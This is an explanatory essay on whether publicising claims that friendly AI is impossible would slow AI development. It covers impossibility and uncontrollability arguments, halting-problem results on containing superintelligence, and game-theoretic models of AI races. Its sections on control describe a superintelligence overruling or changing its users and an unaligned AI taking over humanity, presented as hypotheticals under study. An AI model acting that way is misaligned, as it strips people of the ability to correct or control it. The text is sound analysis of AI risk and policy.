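# Does publicising the impossibility of friendly AI discourage AI research, and would that be a good outcome?

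## What does it mean to say that friendly AI is impossible?

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts in ways good for humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Most researchers now use "aligned" AI to mean much the same thing. Friendliness matters most in a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one yet. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the leading AI companies have said publicly that they are trying to build one, and that today's chatbots are a step towards it.

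Capability research, such as training a larger model on more data, makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid causing catastrophes. Some work is both. Training a model to follow instructions better makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell.

Some people believe that safety research cannot succeed for superintelligence, and that saying so in public might put others off building it. Whether it would depends partly on what they are saying, because "friendly AI is impossible" can mean at least four things:

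1. Friendly superintelligence is impossible in principle, however much people learn and however long they take.
2. It is impossible to prove in advance that a superintelligence will be friendly.
3. Friendly superintelligence is impossible in time. It could exist, but nobody will manage it with present methods, or before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
4. Nobody has shown that friendly superintelligence is possible.

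The word "impossible" can cause confusion because it can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or only that "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2008, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). When Yudkowsky himself called something impossible, he meant only the second.

### Impossible in principle

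The purest example is Rudnick's (2019) argument from definitions in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*. Rudnick defines a superintelligence as something more intelligent than every human. Controlling it means limiting what it can do, and Rudnick argues that anyone who can do this must be at least as intelligent as it is. So if humans controlled a superintelligence, some human would be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition. If the argument works, no discovery could make control possible, because the contradiction lies in the concepts.

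The argument depends on the premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick knows that this fails for ordinary minds. For example, a parasitic fungus can make an ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus then grows out of the ant's body. Rudnick therefore applies the premise only to superintelligences, which avoids the counterexample but assumes something very close to the conclusion. The argument also concerns control, and a friendly AI might not need controlling. People might give a system good goals while it is still weak and never have to restrain it later. Rudnick denies that this would count as control, but even if it wouldn't, the system would still be a friendly AI.

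Yampolskiy's case is much wider. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it, and he takes the hardest version, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself to become smarter. He distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger gives no order, and the car drives to the gym because a workout would do the passenger good.

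Yampolskiy argues that none of these offers both safety and control with complete certainty. Explicit control fails on the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or not. Delegated control leaves the machine in charge, and if its values differ from ours, it will have to overrule us or change us until we agree with it. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control. He then draws on impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, for instance, Conant and Ashby proved that the best simple regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate something far smarter than themselves, because they cannot model it. He also cites past AI failures and people who would misuse AI on purpose.

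The "Disobey!" paradox is weaker support for the impossibility of friendly AI than it seems, because no human employee can carry out that order either, and employers cope with that. The impossibility claim depends far more on the demand for complete certainty. Yampolskiy accepts that people can build "Safer AI", but says that this is not good enough, because with human extinction at stake there is no such thing as partial safety. Someone who would accept a very small risk can agree with him that certainty is out of reach and still think friendly AI is possible.

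Yudkowsky objected to claims of this kind in 2008, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. People often told him that friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraint. He answered that this was a claim about every design that anyone has thought of or ever will, so a single counterexample would refute it. He compared it to claiming that nobody can build a heavier-than-air flying machine. He added that it even covers human minds, though some humans are nice. Because so much was at stake, he wanted people to study the problem in the best available technical detail before declaring it hopeless. Yampolskiy agrees with that demand and offers his paper as an attempt to meet it.

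### Impossible to prove in advance

A weaker claim, supported by theorems, is that people might be able to build a friendly superintelligence but could never be sure beforehand that it would be friendly.

Arguments that friendly AI is impossible go back to the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why using the example of a librarian who catalogues, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author looks up the entry for his own book and does the opposite, so whatever the librarian writes there will be wrong.

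Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into an argument about AI. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm-checker. Given any program $R$ and any input $D$, it determines in finite time, and always correctly, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm humans. Now take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and write a new program called HaltHarm with two steps:

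1. Run $T$ on $I$.
2. Do something that harms humans.

The first step is harmless, since it is only calculation on an isolated machine. HaltHarm reaches the second step only if $T$ stops. So:

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{TRUE} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

With the harm-checker, we could solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so the harm-checker cannot exist.

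That result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any other program, and that its input is the state of the world, which can be arbitrarily complicated. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every program there is.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which distinguishes between arbitrary programs and particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict all programs, yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this point, and Yampolskiy gives the example of a simple tic-tac-toe program,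 whose source code anyone can check to confirm that it is safe. The limit on judging every program therefore does not stop anyone from building a particular program that people can check.

The added assumption is harder to dismiss. If a machine will run any program it is given, the problem returns even though the machine itself is one particular program, because its inputs can vary without limit. CSER answers that engineers don't have to build an AI that way. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people don't execute programs at random, and engineers could design an AI that doesn't either.

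Melo and colleagues go further and describe how to build such systems. They agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But starting with components that provably have the right property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it, can produce an unlimited number of provably aligned AIs. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so in theory a tester could try every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because even a 300-bit input, which is less than a line of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. A judging program checks every output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default, so every final output is sure to pass. They admit that the main difficulty is writing a judging program that captures what humans value.

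Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that people can sometimes check whether a fixed system is safe at one instant. But a general AI would rewrite itself, and no algorithm can tell from today's certificate whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. A supervising AI would not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would also be a general AI and need its own supervisor. On this account, only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such a system as narrow AI.

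The loophole that CSER found remains, but it is smaller. No algorithm can judge every self-modifying system, but a designer could build a system that accepts only changes that come with a machine-checkable proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses methods like this and treats each as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. The dispute is therefore about how much generality, speed or exactness a system can give up and still be a superintelligence, which computability theory cannot settle.

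Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in these debates, has a broader doubt about looking for fundamental obstacles. He thinks that AIs both friendly and efficient almost certainly exist among all possible designs. Researchers might show that certain approaches fail, but he thinks such a result would realistically cover only a tiny part of the space of designs, and he doesn't see why it would be particularly valuable. He still expects friendly AI to take much more time and effort than unfriendly AI, for many messy reasons rather than one deep one. The computability theorems partly escape his objection because they cover all programs. However, they rule out a universal test, and friendly designs can exist without one.

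It is also unclear how much the lack of a guarantee should worry people. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that engineers can at best reduce a practical checker's error rate, never bring it to zero. In the original preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observed that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They did not think it obvious that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence.

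### Impossible in time

The best-known recent statement that superintelligence would be fatal does not rely on computability. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Their thesis, which Lawfare quotes in full, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

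The book's title is more absolute than its thesis. Because techniques change and understanding can improve, the book leaves room for someone to build a friendly superintelligence later, by different methods. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky stated that none of his argument was about impossibility in principle. He asks readers to imagine a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work, and complains that nobody has it. This doesn't retract his 2008 warning, because in the passage where he gave it, he already thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would get around to solving it in time.

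This claim depends heavily on how much time there is. *The Problem* gives the view of MIRI's research scientists that if developers build smarter-than-human AI this decade, it will cause an unprecedented catastrophe. MIRI also would not rule out such an AI within a year or two.

Scientists who have worked inside the laboratories can be more hopeful without claiming to have the answer. Jan Leike, who led alignment teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He added that the work still has to get done. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also quoted by Transformer, thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if governments had the will to coordinate and safety work received significant investment. If he is right that the risk depends heavily on how hard people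 try, "nobody will manage it in time" is partly a forecast of human effort, and it could turn out false because enough people believed it and tried harder.

### Nobody has shown that it is possible

Yampolskiy opens his paper with a more modest complaint, that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it, but skipped that step with AI control. He found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem can be solved. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'*, similarly complains that researchers typically assert in one confident sentence that alignment is solvable, sometimes adding a loose analogy.

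The optimists Yampolskiy quotes give reasons but nothing close to a proof. Tobias Baumann put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80%, partly because designers have complete freedom over how an AI works inside and need only one approach that succeeds. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that clean algorithmic problems are usually either solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so early failure is poor evidence of anything. Yampolskiy found that the pessimists he surveyed had no proofs either. People can easily move from saying that nobody has shown friendly AI can work to saying that it cannot work, which is a far stronger claim based on the same evidence.

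### What follows from each claim

If friendly superintelligence is impossible in principle, there is a strong case for relinquishment, a decision never to build superintelligence. Postponing its construction would gain nothing, because no later discovery would make it safe. Safety research may still be worth doing on weaker systems, but no amount of it would justify building superintelligence.

If friendly superintelligence is impossible only in the sense that it can't be worked out before superintelligence is built, that is an argument for delay. Yudkowsky once said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failing. Extra time helps only if researchers use it, so on this view safety research becomes more urgent and capability research should wait for it.

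The lack of a proof in advance that an AI is friendly could support a rule that developers may run only systems that people can verify. Someone who accepts a small error rate might think it supports only a requirement for very careful testing. If the problem is just that nobody has shown friendly AI to be possible, the natural response is to fund research into whether it is, preferably before anyone builds a superintelligence.

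A proof that friendly AI is impossible would not automatically imply that people should stop developing AI. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) offer what they call a mathematical proof that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They propose running many AI agents with different aims so that no single one comes to dominate, and they do not conclude that development should stop. To draw that conclusion from their theorem, a reader would also have to believe that imperfect safety is not worth having.

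Audiences may not distinguish these claims either. "Friendly AI is impossible" is much easier to repeat than "friendly AI is impossible with current techniques in the time we have left". A funder who takes the short version literally has a good reason to stop paying for safety research, the work that a delay would make time for.

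## Why might people stop building AI if they learned it could not be made safe?

The same short version might also discourage the people who build AI. Paul Christiano made this argument in an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts about why he was more optimistic than MIRI. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that even finding out that alignment is impossible can help, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, which makes it more likely that everyone can coordinate not to build one.

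People might stop because an unfriendly superintelligence could destroy its builder along with everyone else. A developer who was sure of this would have nothing to gain by building one, and no reason to race a rival to do so, because the rival would gain nothing either. Overfishing is different because each crew still profits from its own catch, so knowing that the fish are running out doesn't make anyone stop.

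In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, AI Impacts asked Christiano how he would react to learning that AI built by methods like today's was impossible to align. He said it depended on exactly what he had learned and how. He would not find it especially damning if no method worked perfectly for arbitrarily sophisticated AI, since people might still succeed almost all the time. Learning that any AI built this way would definitely kill everyone sounded bad to him, but he said "maybe people just won't destroy the world".

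It also mattered to him who else would be convinced. Developers who hear only that trial and error may fail can reasonably keep trying, but they would have much less reason to if they saw a really good argument that it cannot work. He would be much less hopeful if the problem were insoluble and nobody could explain why any better than MIRI already did. His argument therefore supports publishing a convincing demonstration of impossibility far more than repeating the assertion.

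Ben Goertzel (2010), an opponent of the warnings, had already accepted much of the same reasoning. He wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* in reply to followers of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), who had told him that his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, amounted to killing everyone. The "Scary Idea" was that working towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that anyone who fully accepted this should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory about how to build one. He also thought the idea would do harm if more people believed it, because he expected AGI to cure diseases and help humanity survive its other technologies.

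Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible. If he was right, and if the Scary Idea is also true that an AGI without a safety proof would probably be deadly, then nobody should ever build AGI. Goertzel rejected the Scary Idea because he saw no good argument for it, so he kept building, and a developer who shares his view would not stop just because safety can't be guaranteed.

### How a warning could reduce research

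Wei Dai's 2012 post *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* applied the argument to AI research in general. Building a superintelligence that shares human values seemed very difficult to Dai, who therefore considered any progress bad if it brings forward the date by which people must solve that problem without helping to solve it. On this account, researchers can't excuse a project just because it has no chance of producing a superintelligence, since it still does harm if it shortens the time left.

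When a reader asked what anyone could expect a convinced researcher to do, Dai suggested several ways to use the argument:

- Persuade more AI researchers to lend it credibility.
- Convince the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to choose other careers.
- Hire the most promising researchers to work in secret.
- Take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers.
- Publicise it enough that the most promising people never enter the field.

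These responses would not all have the same effect. A funding agency can cut a programme even if its scientists disagree, while a career change requires the scientist to agree. Working in secret gives others less to build on but doesn't necessarily reduce research. Dai meant secrecy for researchers who accepted the argument but would not give up their life's work. Another participant thought secret progress was the worst kind, because no outsider would catch the mistakes.

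Dai hoped only to slow AI down, and had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his own ideas about decision theory. Slowing the field might only require some of the best people to leave, though others in the thread doubted that researchers would quit. Christiano's goal of preventing superintelligence altogether is much harder, because it requires restraint from everyone able to build it. It is also difficult to decide which research should stop. When a reader asked whether statistics, speech recognition or self-driving cars counted as AI progress, Dai conceded that there was no natural line and that the argument could even extend to computer hardware.

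### A game with two laboratories

A simple game shows how strong the warning has to be. Two laboratories each decide whether to build a superintelligence. Whoever builds it first causes a catastrophe with probability $p$, in which case both get 0. Otherwise the winner gets $W$ and the loser gets $L$. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither builds, each gets $S$. For illustration, let $W=100$, $S=60$ and $L=20$, so that winning without a catastrophe is better than neither building, which is better than losing without a catastrophe.

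Suppose first that the rival refrains. Building then gives an expected $(1-p)W$ and refraining gives $S$, so building is better when

$$p < 1-\frac{S}{W} = 0.4$$

If the rival builds, refraining gives $20(1-p)$. Joining the race gives $(1-p)(W+L)/2$, or $60(1-p)$. Joining is better at every value of $p$ below 1.

| Chance of catastrophe | Rival refrains: value of refraining | Rival refrains: value of building | Rival builds: value of refraining | Rival builds: value of building |
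|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 16 | 48 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of catastrophe is below 40%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory does better by building, regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had built. A warning that raised everyone's estimate from 5% to 30% would therefore not stop either of them.

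Above 0.4, the game has two stable outcomes. Either both laboratories refrain or both race, and in each case neither wants to switch alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the others to leave. The fear of losing to a rival stops being a reason to build only when $p=1$.

Higher estimates of the danger still help between those points, because they reduce the trust each laboratory needs. If a laboratory thinks its rival will refrain with probability $t$, then with these values refraining is better when

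$$t > \frac{2(1-p)}{3p}$$

At a 50% chance of catastrophe, the laboratory will hold back only if it is at least 67% confident that its rival will too. The confidence required falls to 29% at a 70% chance of catastrophe, and to about 7% at 90%. The impossibility claim could therefore lead laboratories to stop even if they aren't certain of catastrophe, but each would need some reason to expect the other to hold back.

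That is why common knowledge matters. Suppose one laboratory puts the risk at 90% and knows that its rival puts it at 10%. It expects the rival to build, so by its own estimates joining the race is worth 6 and staying out is worth 2. Convincing only one laboratory therefore doesn't stop it from racing. Even if both are convinced, each may race if it doesn't know that the other is. A public demonstration has an advantage over two private briefings because each laboratory can see that the other has heard it.

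The game leaves out some reasons to stop. It ignores the cost of building, which might deter a laboratory when the expected gain is tiny. It also assumes that a second competitor adds no danger. Suppose instead that each laboratory's AI has an independent chance $p$ of destroying everyone, even if it comes second. Joining a rival's race is then worth $60(1-p)^2$ and staying out is worth $20(1-p)$, so staying out is better once $p$ exceeds two-thirds. A laboratory that believed the risk was this high would stop even if it did not trust its rival to stop.

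*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, analyses a nearly identical game. In it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe reaches the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured against a world where nobody builds. In the example above, that threshold is 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. For people who regard extinction as incomparably worse than anything they could win, a modest risk is therefore enough reason to stop if they can trust their rival to stop too, even if they never hear that friendly AI is impossible.

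### Do greater dangers always favour restraint?

Several more detailed models have the same broad pattern. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets $A$ and the other gets $B$. Acceleration by either imposes a cost $c$ on both. A country at the baseline pace has a chance $x$, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating is always better while

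$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

Beyond that point, mutual acceleration and mutual restraint are both stable. For example, if the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, the expected harm has to exceed 20 for mutual restraint to be stable. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and conclude that cooperation would require ways to establish common knowledge and verify what each side is doing.

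Restraint can also be the only stable outcome even when catastrophe is not certain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), when players must choose to be always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe development is stable if the risk of catastrophe is below about 0.52. Both are stable from there up to about 0.92, and above that only safe development is. Safe development can be the only stable choice because the catastrophe affects only the winner, so a cautious loser keeps a small payoff however high the risk. If the catastrophe affected every player, the upper boundary would move to 1, as in the two-laboratory game.

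Firms might also slow AI development to protect their profits, even if they have no concern for humanity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and continually adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety. When it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing. The safer period is worth more to the leader than the ground it loses.

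Tan (2025) concludes the opposite in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that a worse potential catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Each competitor chooses when to deploy AGI while its rival is already racing. A catastrophe would hit both of them, whoever deployed first, so its harm cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Tan finds that a larger catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a net loss from doing so.

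The disagreement arises largely because Abraham and colleagues ask whether two countries will begin a race, while Tan assumes that they are already in one and that the follower gets almost nothing. Tan's assumption resembles the right-hand side of the table, where the rival is building anyway. But Tan explains the race by arguing that a slim chance of controlling AGI is better than the follower's zero chance. Someone who believed that nobody could control it would no longer have that reason to hurry. Telling competitors only how terrible the catastrophe would be may therefore discourage them less than convincing them that they have no chance of avoiding it.

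### What if the prize is larger, or smaller?

Shah is less worried about races than many of his colleagues because he thinks developers usually gain little by racing. Going slightly faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future but makes extinction slightly more likely, which he considers a bad trade for each developer. The equilibrium is then for everyone to be cautious. The two-laboratory game gives the same result if winning and losing are almost equally good. With $W=62$, $L=58$ and $S=60$, mutual restraint is stable once the risk passes about 3%. Joining a rival's race gains at most 2 points, so even a small increase in danger from joining could outweigh the gain.

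Shah made two exceptions. He would worry more if the risk was real but not everyone agreed that it was, or if racing a little harder made someone much more likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The first is a good reason to publicise a well-supported warning, though a warning is less likely to fix the second.

Hostility between competitors makes losing worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this leads teams to cut safety. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the others, where $e$ is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0.

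Suppose that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$ on average, so the expected gain is $se\varepsilon/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those its AI is now more dangerous, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

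$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

with full safety whenever the formula would give more than 1. Take $\mu=1$ and two teams for whom a rival's success is as bad as disaster, so that $e=1$. Each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and the enmity is only 0.5, both choose full safety.

A warning about superintelligence can make both the danger and the prize look larger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks that governments convinced enough to take safety seriously would also realise that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently. In the two-laboratory game, doubling the value of winning to 200 raises the threshold for stable restraint from 0.4 to 0.7. A message that raised the perceived danger by less than it raised this threshold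 could make restraint less likely.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the same reasoning favours restraint. If a superintelligence could overpower a rival superpower's military, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. States that understand this should prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one country decides to race, its opponents become more likely to race too. These arguments are persuasive about what states should want, but each state would still need evidence of what the other is doing.

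### What if there is no safe way to build it?

Many of these models assume that someone can build AI safely by going slowly, which would be false if the strongest impossibility claim were true. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team builds AI and can make it fully safe. Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly develop AGI. In both models, restraint means building AI more carefully.

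Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause for maximum safety. If they consider loss of control harmful enough compared with the benefits of winning, pausing is in each state's own interest. If they consider it less harmful, they may need to trust each other before pausing, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to overtake it, or both may race. But a state that pauses in this model can still win with a safe superintelligence, and that reward would disappear if friendly AI were impossible. Roussel and colleagues also point to opinion polls and experts' statements as signs that the perceived harm is rising. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence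 until it is safe.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows why removing the safe option could make restraint harder. Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's maximum speed of development. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate $\beta$. If the danger is a constant hazard $\lambda$ whenever AI is ahead of safety, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium when

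$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

and permanent racing stops being one above $(1-g)\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, those boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research almost stands still, they rise to nearly 1 and 2.

A firm gains less from slowing down if safety will never catch up and let it grow again. In this model, the impossibility claim therefore raises the danger that firms expect but also lowers what they can gain by waiting. A profit-seeking company might be easier to persuade to slow down if it is told that AI cannot be made safe yet than if it is told that AI never can be, unless the second claim comes with a much higher estimate of the danger.

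Restraint also depends on whether firms can observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, restraint fails if firms can hide new capabilities for too long, because a cheat builds up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger. But in their model each team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't use the information to catch a cheat and respond. The ability to respond seems more important for an agreement to stop building AI.

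### Does nobody want an unaligned AI?

All of this assumes that developers would hate the result, and Christiano himself was not entirely sure that it would be so bad. He told AI Impacts that he was optimistic partly because an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", though he added that this contributed little to his optimism.

Some people go further and would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that such a succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of fearing it. In the game, let $V$ be the value that a laboratory places on a world where an unaligned AI has taken over. If its rival refrains, it prefers to build whenever

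$$p < \frac{W-S}{W-V}$$

With $V=0$ the threshold is 0.4, as before, and with $V=50$ it rises to 0.8. If the laboratory thinks a world of AI successors is exactly as good as one without superintelligence ($V=60$), no probability short of certainty will deter it. If it thinks a world of AI successors is better ($V>60$), even certainty will not deter it.

Wanting to transform humanity does not by itself make someone indifferent to human extinction. Goertzel wanted to become a "transhuman superbeing", but he also wanted ordinary humans to continue if they chose to, and he did not want anyone to wipe them out.

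Developers can also differ over how good the world is without superintelligence. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for one individual, building it quickly could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. If that person values a world without superintelligence at 20 instead of 60, and a catastrophe at 0, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Evidence that friendly AI is impossible could still change that person's mind, because an unfriendly one would not deliver the longer life. Such evidence would not deter someone who wants AI to replace humanity, and one such developer with enough money could build it even if everyone else held back, which is an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse.

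## Why might researchers carry on even if they believe the warning?

Researchers can keep building AI without wanting it to replace humanity. Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that AI researchers probably don't want to destroy the world, and that many of them agree AI is a serious threat to human survival. Some have explained why they carried on anyway. Better evidence of danger would undermine only some of their reasons.

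### "Someone else will build it"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which could attract many of the top fifty or so people in the field, with some kind of nonprofit ensuring that the technology belonged to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Musk replied "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI followed about six months later.

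Tech Emails lists the email among the documents from Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding vision to make money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported evidence from the case that the two men had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely and responsibly than Google and Facebook. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after a jury sided with OpenAI. The email is better evidence of motive than what people say in court eleven years later, because Altman wrote it before he had a company to defend, though he was also trying to interest Musk in a project.

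In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton was claiming only that his work had made no difference, whereas Altman was claiming that a new project would make things better.

Altman's argument therefore holds only if the newcomer is safer than the company it overtakes and its arrival doesn't make everyone else hurry. Every developer who reasons this way also becomes the "someone else" that its rivals cite as their reason to carry on.

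Even if a rival is certain to race, joining in may be a mistake. Grace made a simple model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety but gets half the benefit of the other developer's safety work. Putting all its effort into safety cuts the other developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but is still its best choice, because making the rival's AI half as safe as it could be is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. Grace doesn't think highly of her models, and the answer changes with the numbers, but they show that one developer's decision to race doesn't automatically mean others must race too.

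### Curiosity

Hinton had given a different reason eight years earlier, at a Royal Society meeting in 2015. He told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), which reports the exchange, describes his answer as an echo of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb.

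At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet ...", and you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, transcript edited by Polenberg, 2002). He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, he and his fellow government advisers had unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build one. They thought it could probably be built, but objected because they did not want such a weapon to exist. Oppenheimer found it hard to imagine that their report would have had the same tone if they had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951, when they had better design ideas. They did not raise the moral questions again in their later reports.

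An ethical objection that had united a committee of eminent scientists faded once there was a good way to build the weapon. Curiosity doesn't fully explain the change, because Oppenheimer also said that with his later technical knowledge he would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon from the Soviet Union. Still, the precedent is discouraging for anyone warning AI researchers today, whose methods already work very well.

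Hinton's case is a fairly weak test, because carrying on with fascinating work is easier when the danger is 55 years away. In 2015 he doubted that people could control an AI, comparing it to a child trying to control its parents, but he didn't expect one before 2070. His two answers also show that refuting a researcher's stated justification may achieve little. In 2015 he set the usual arguments aside in favour of "the truth", and in 2023 he called his own argument, that somebody else would have done it, an excuse.

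### "My own work is harmless"

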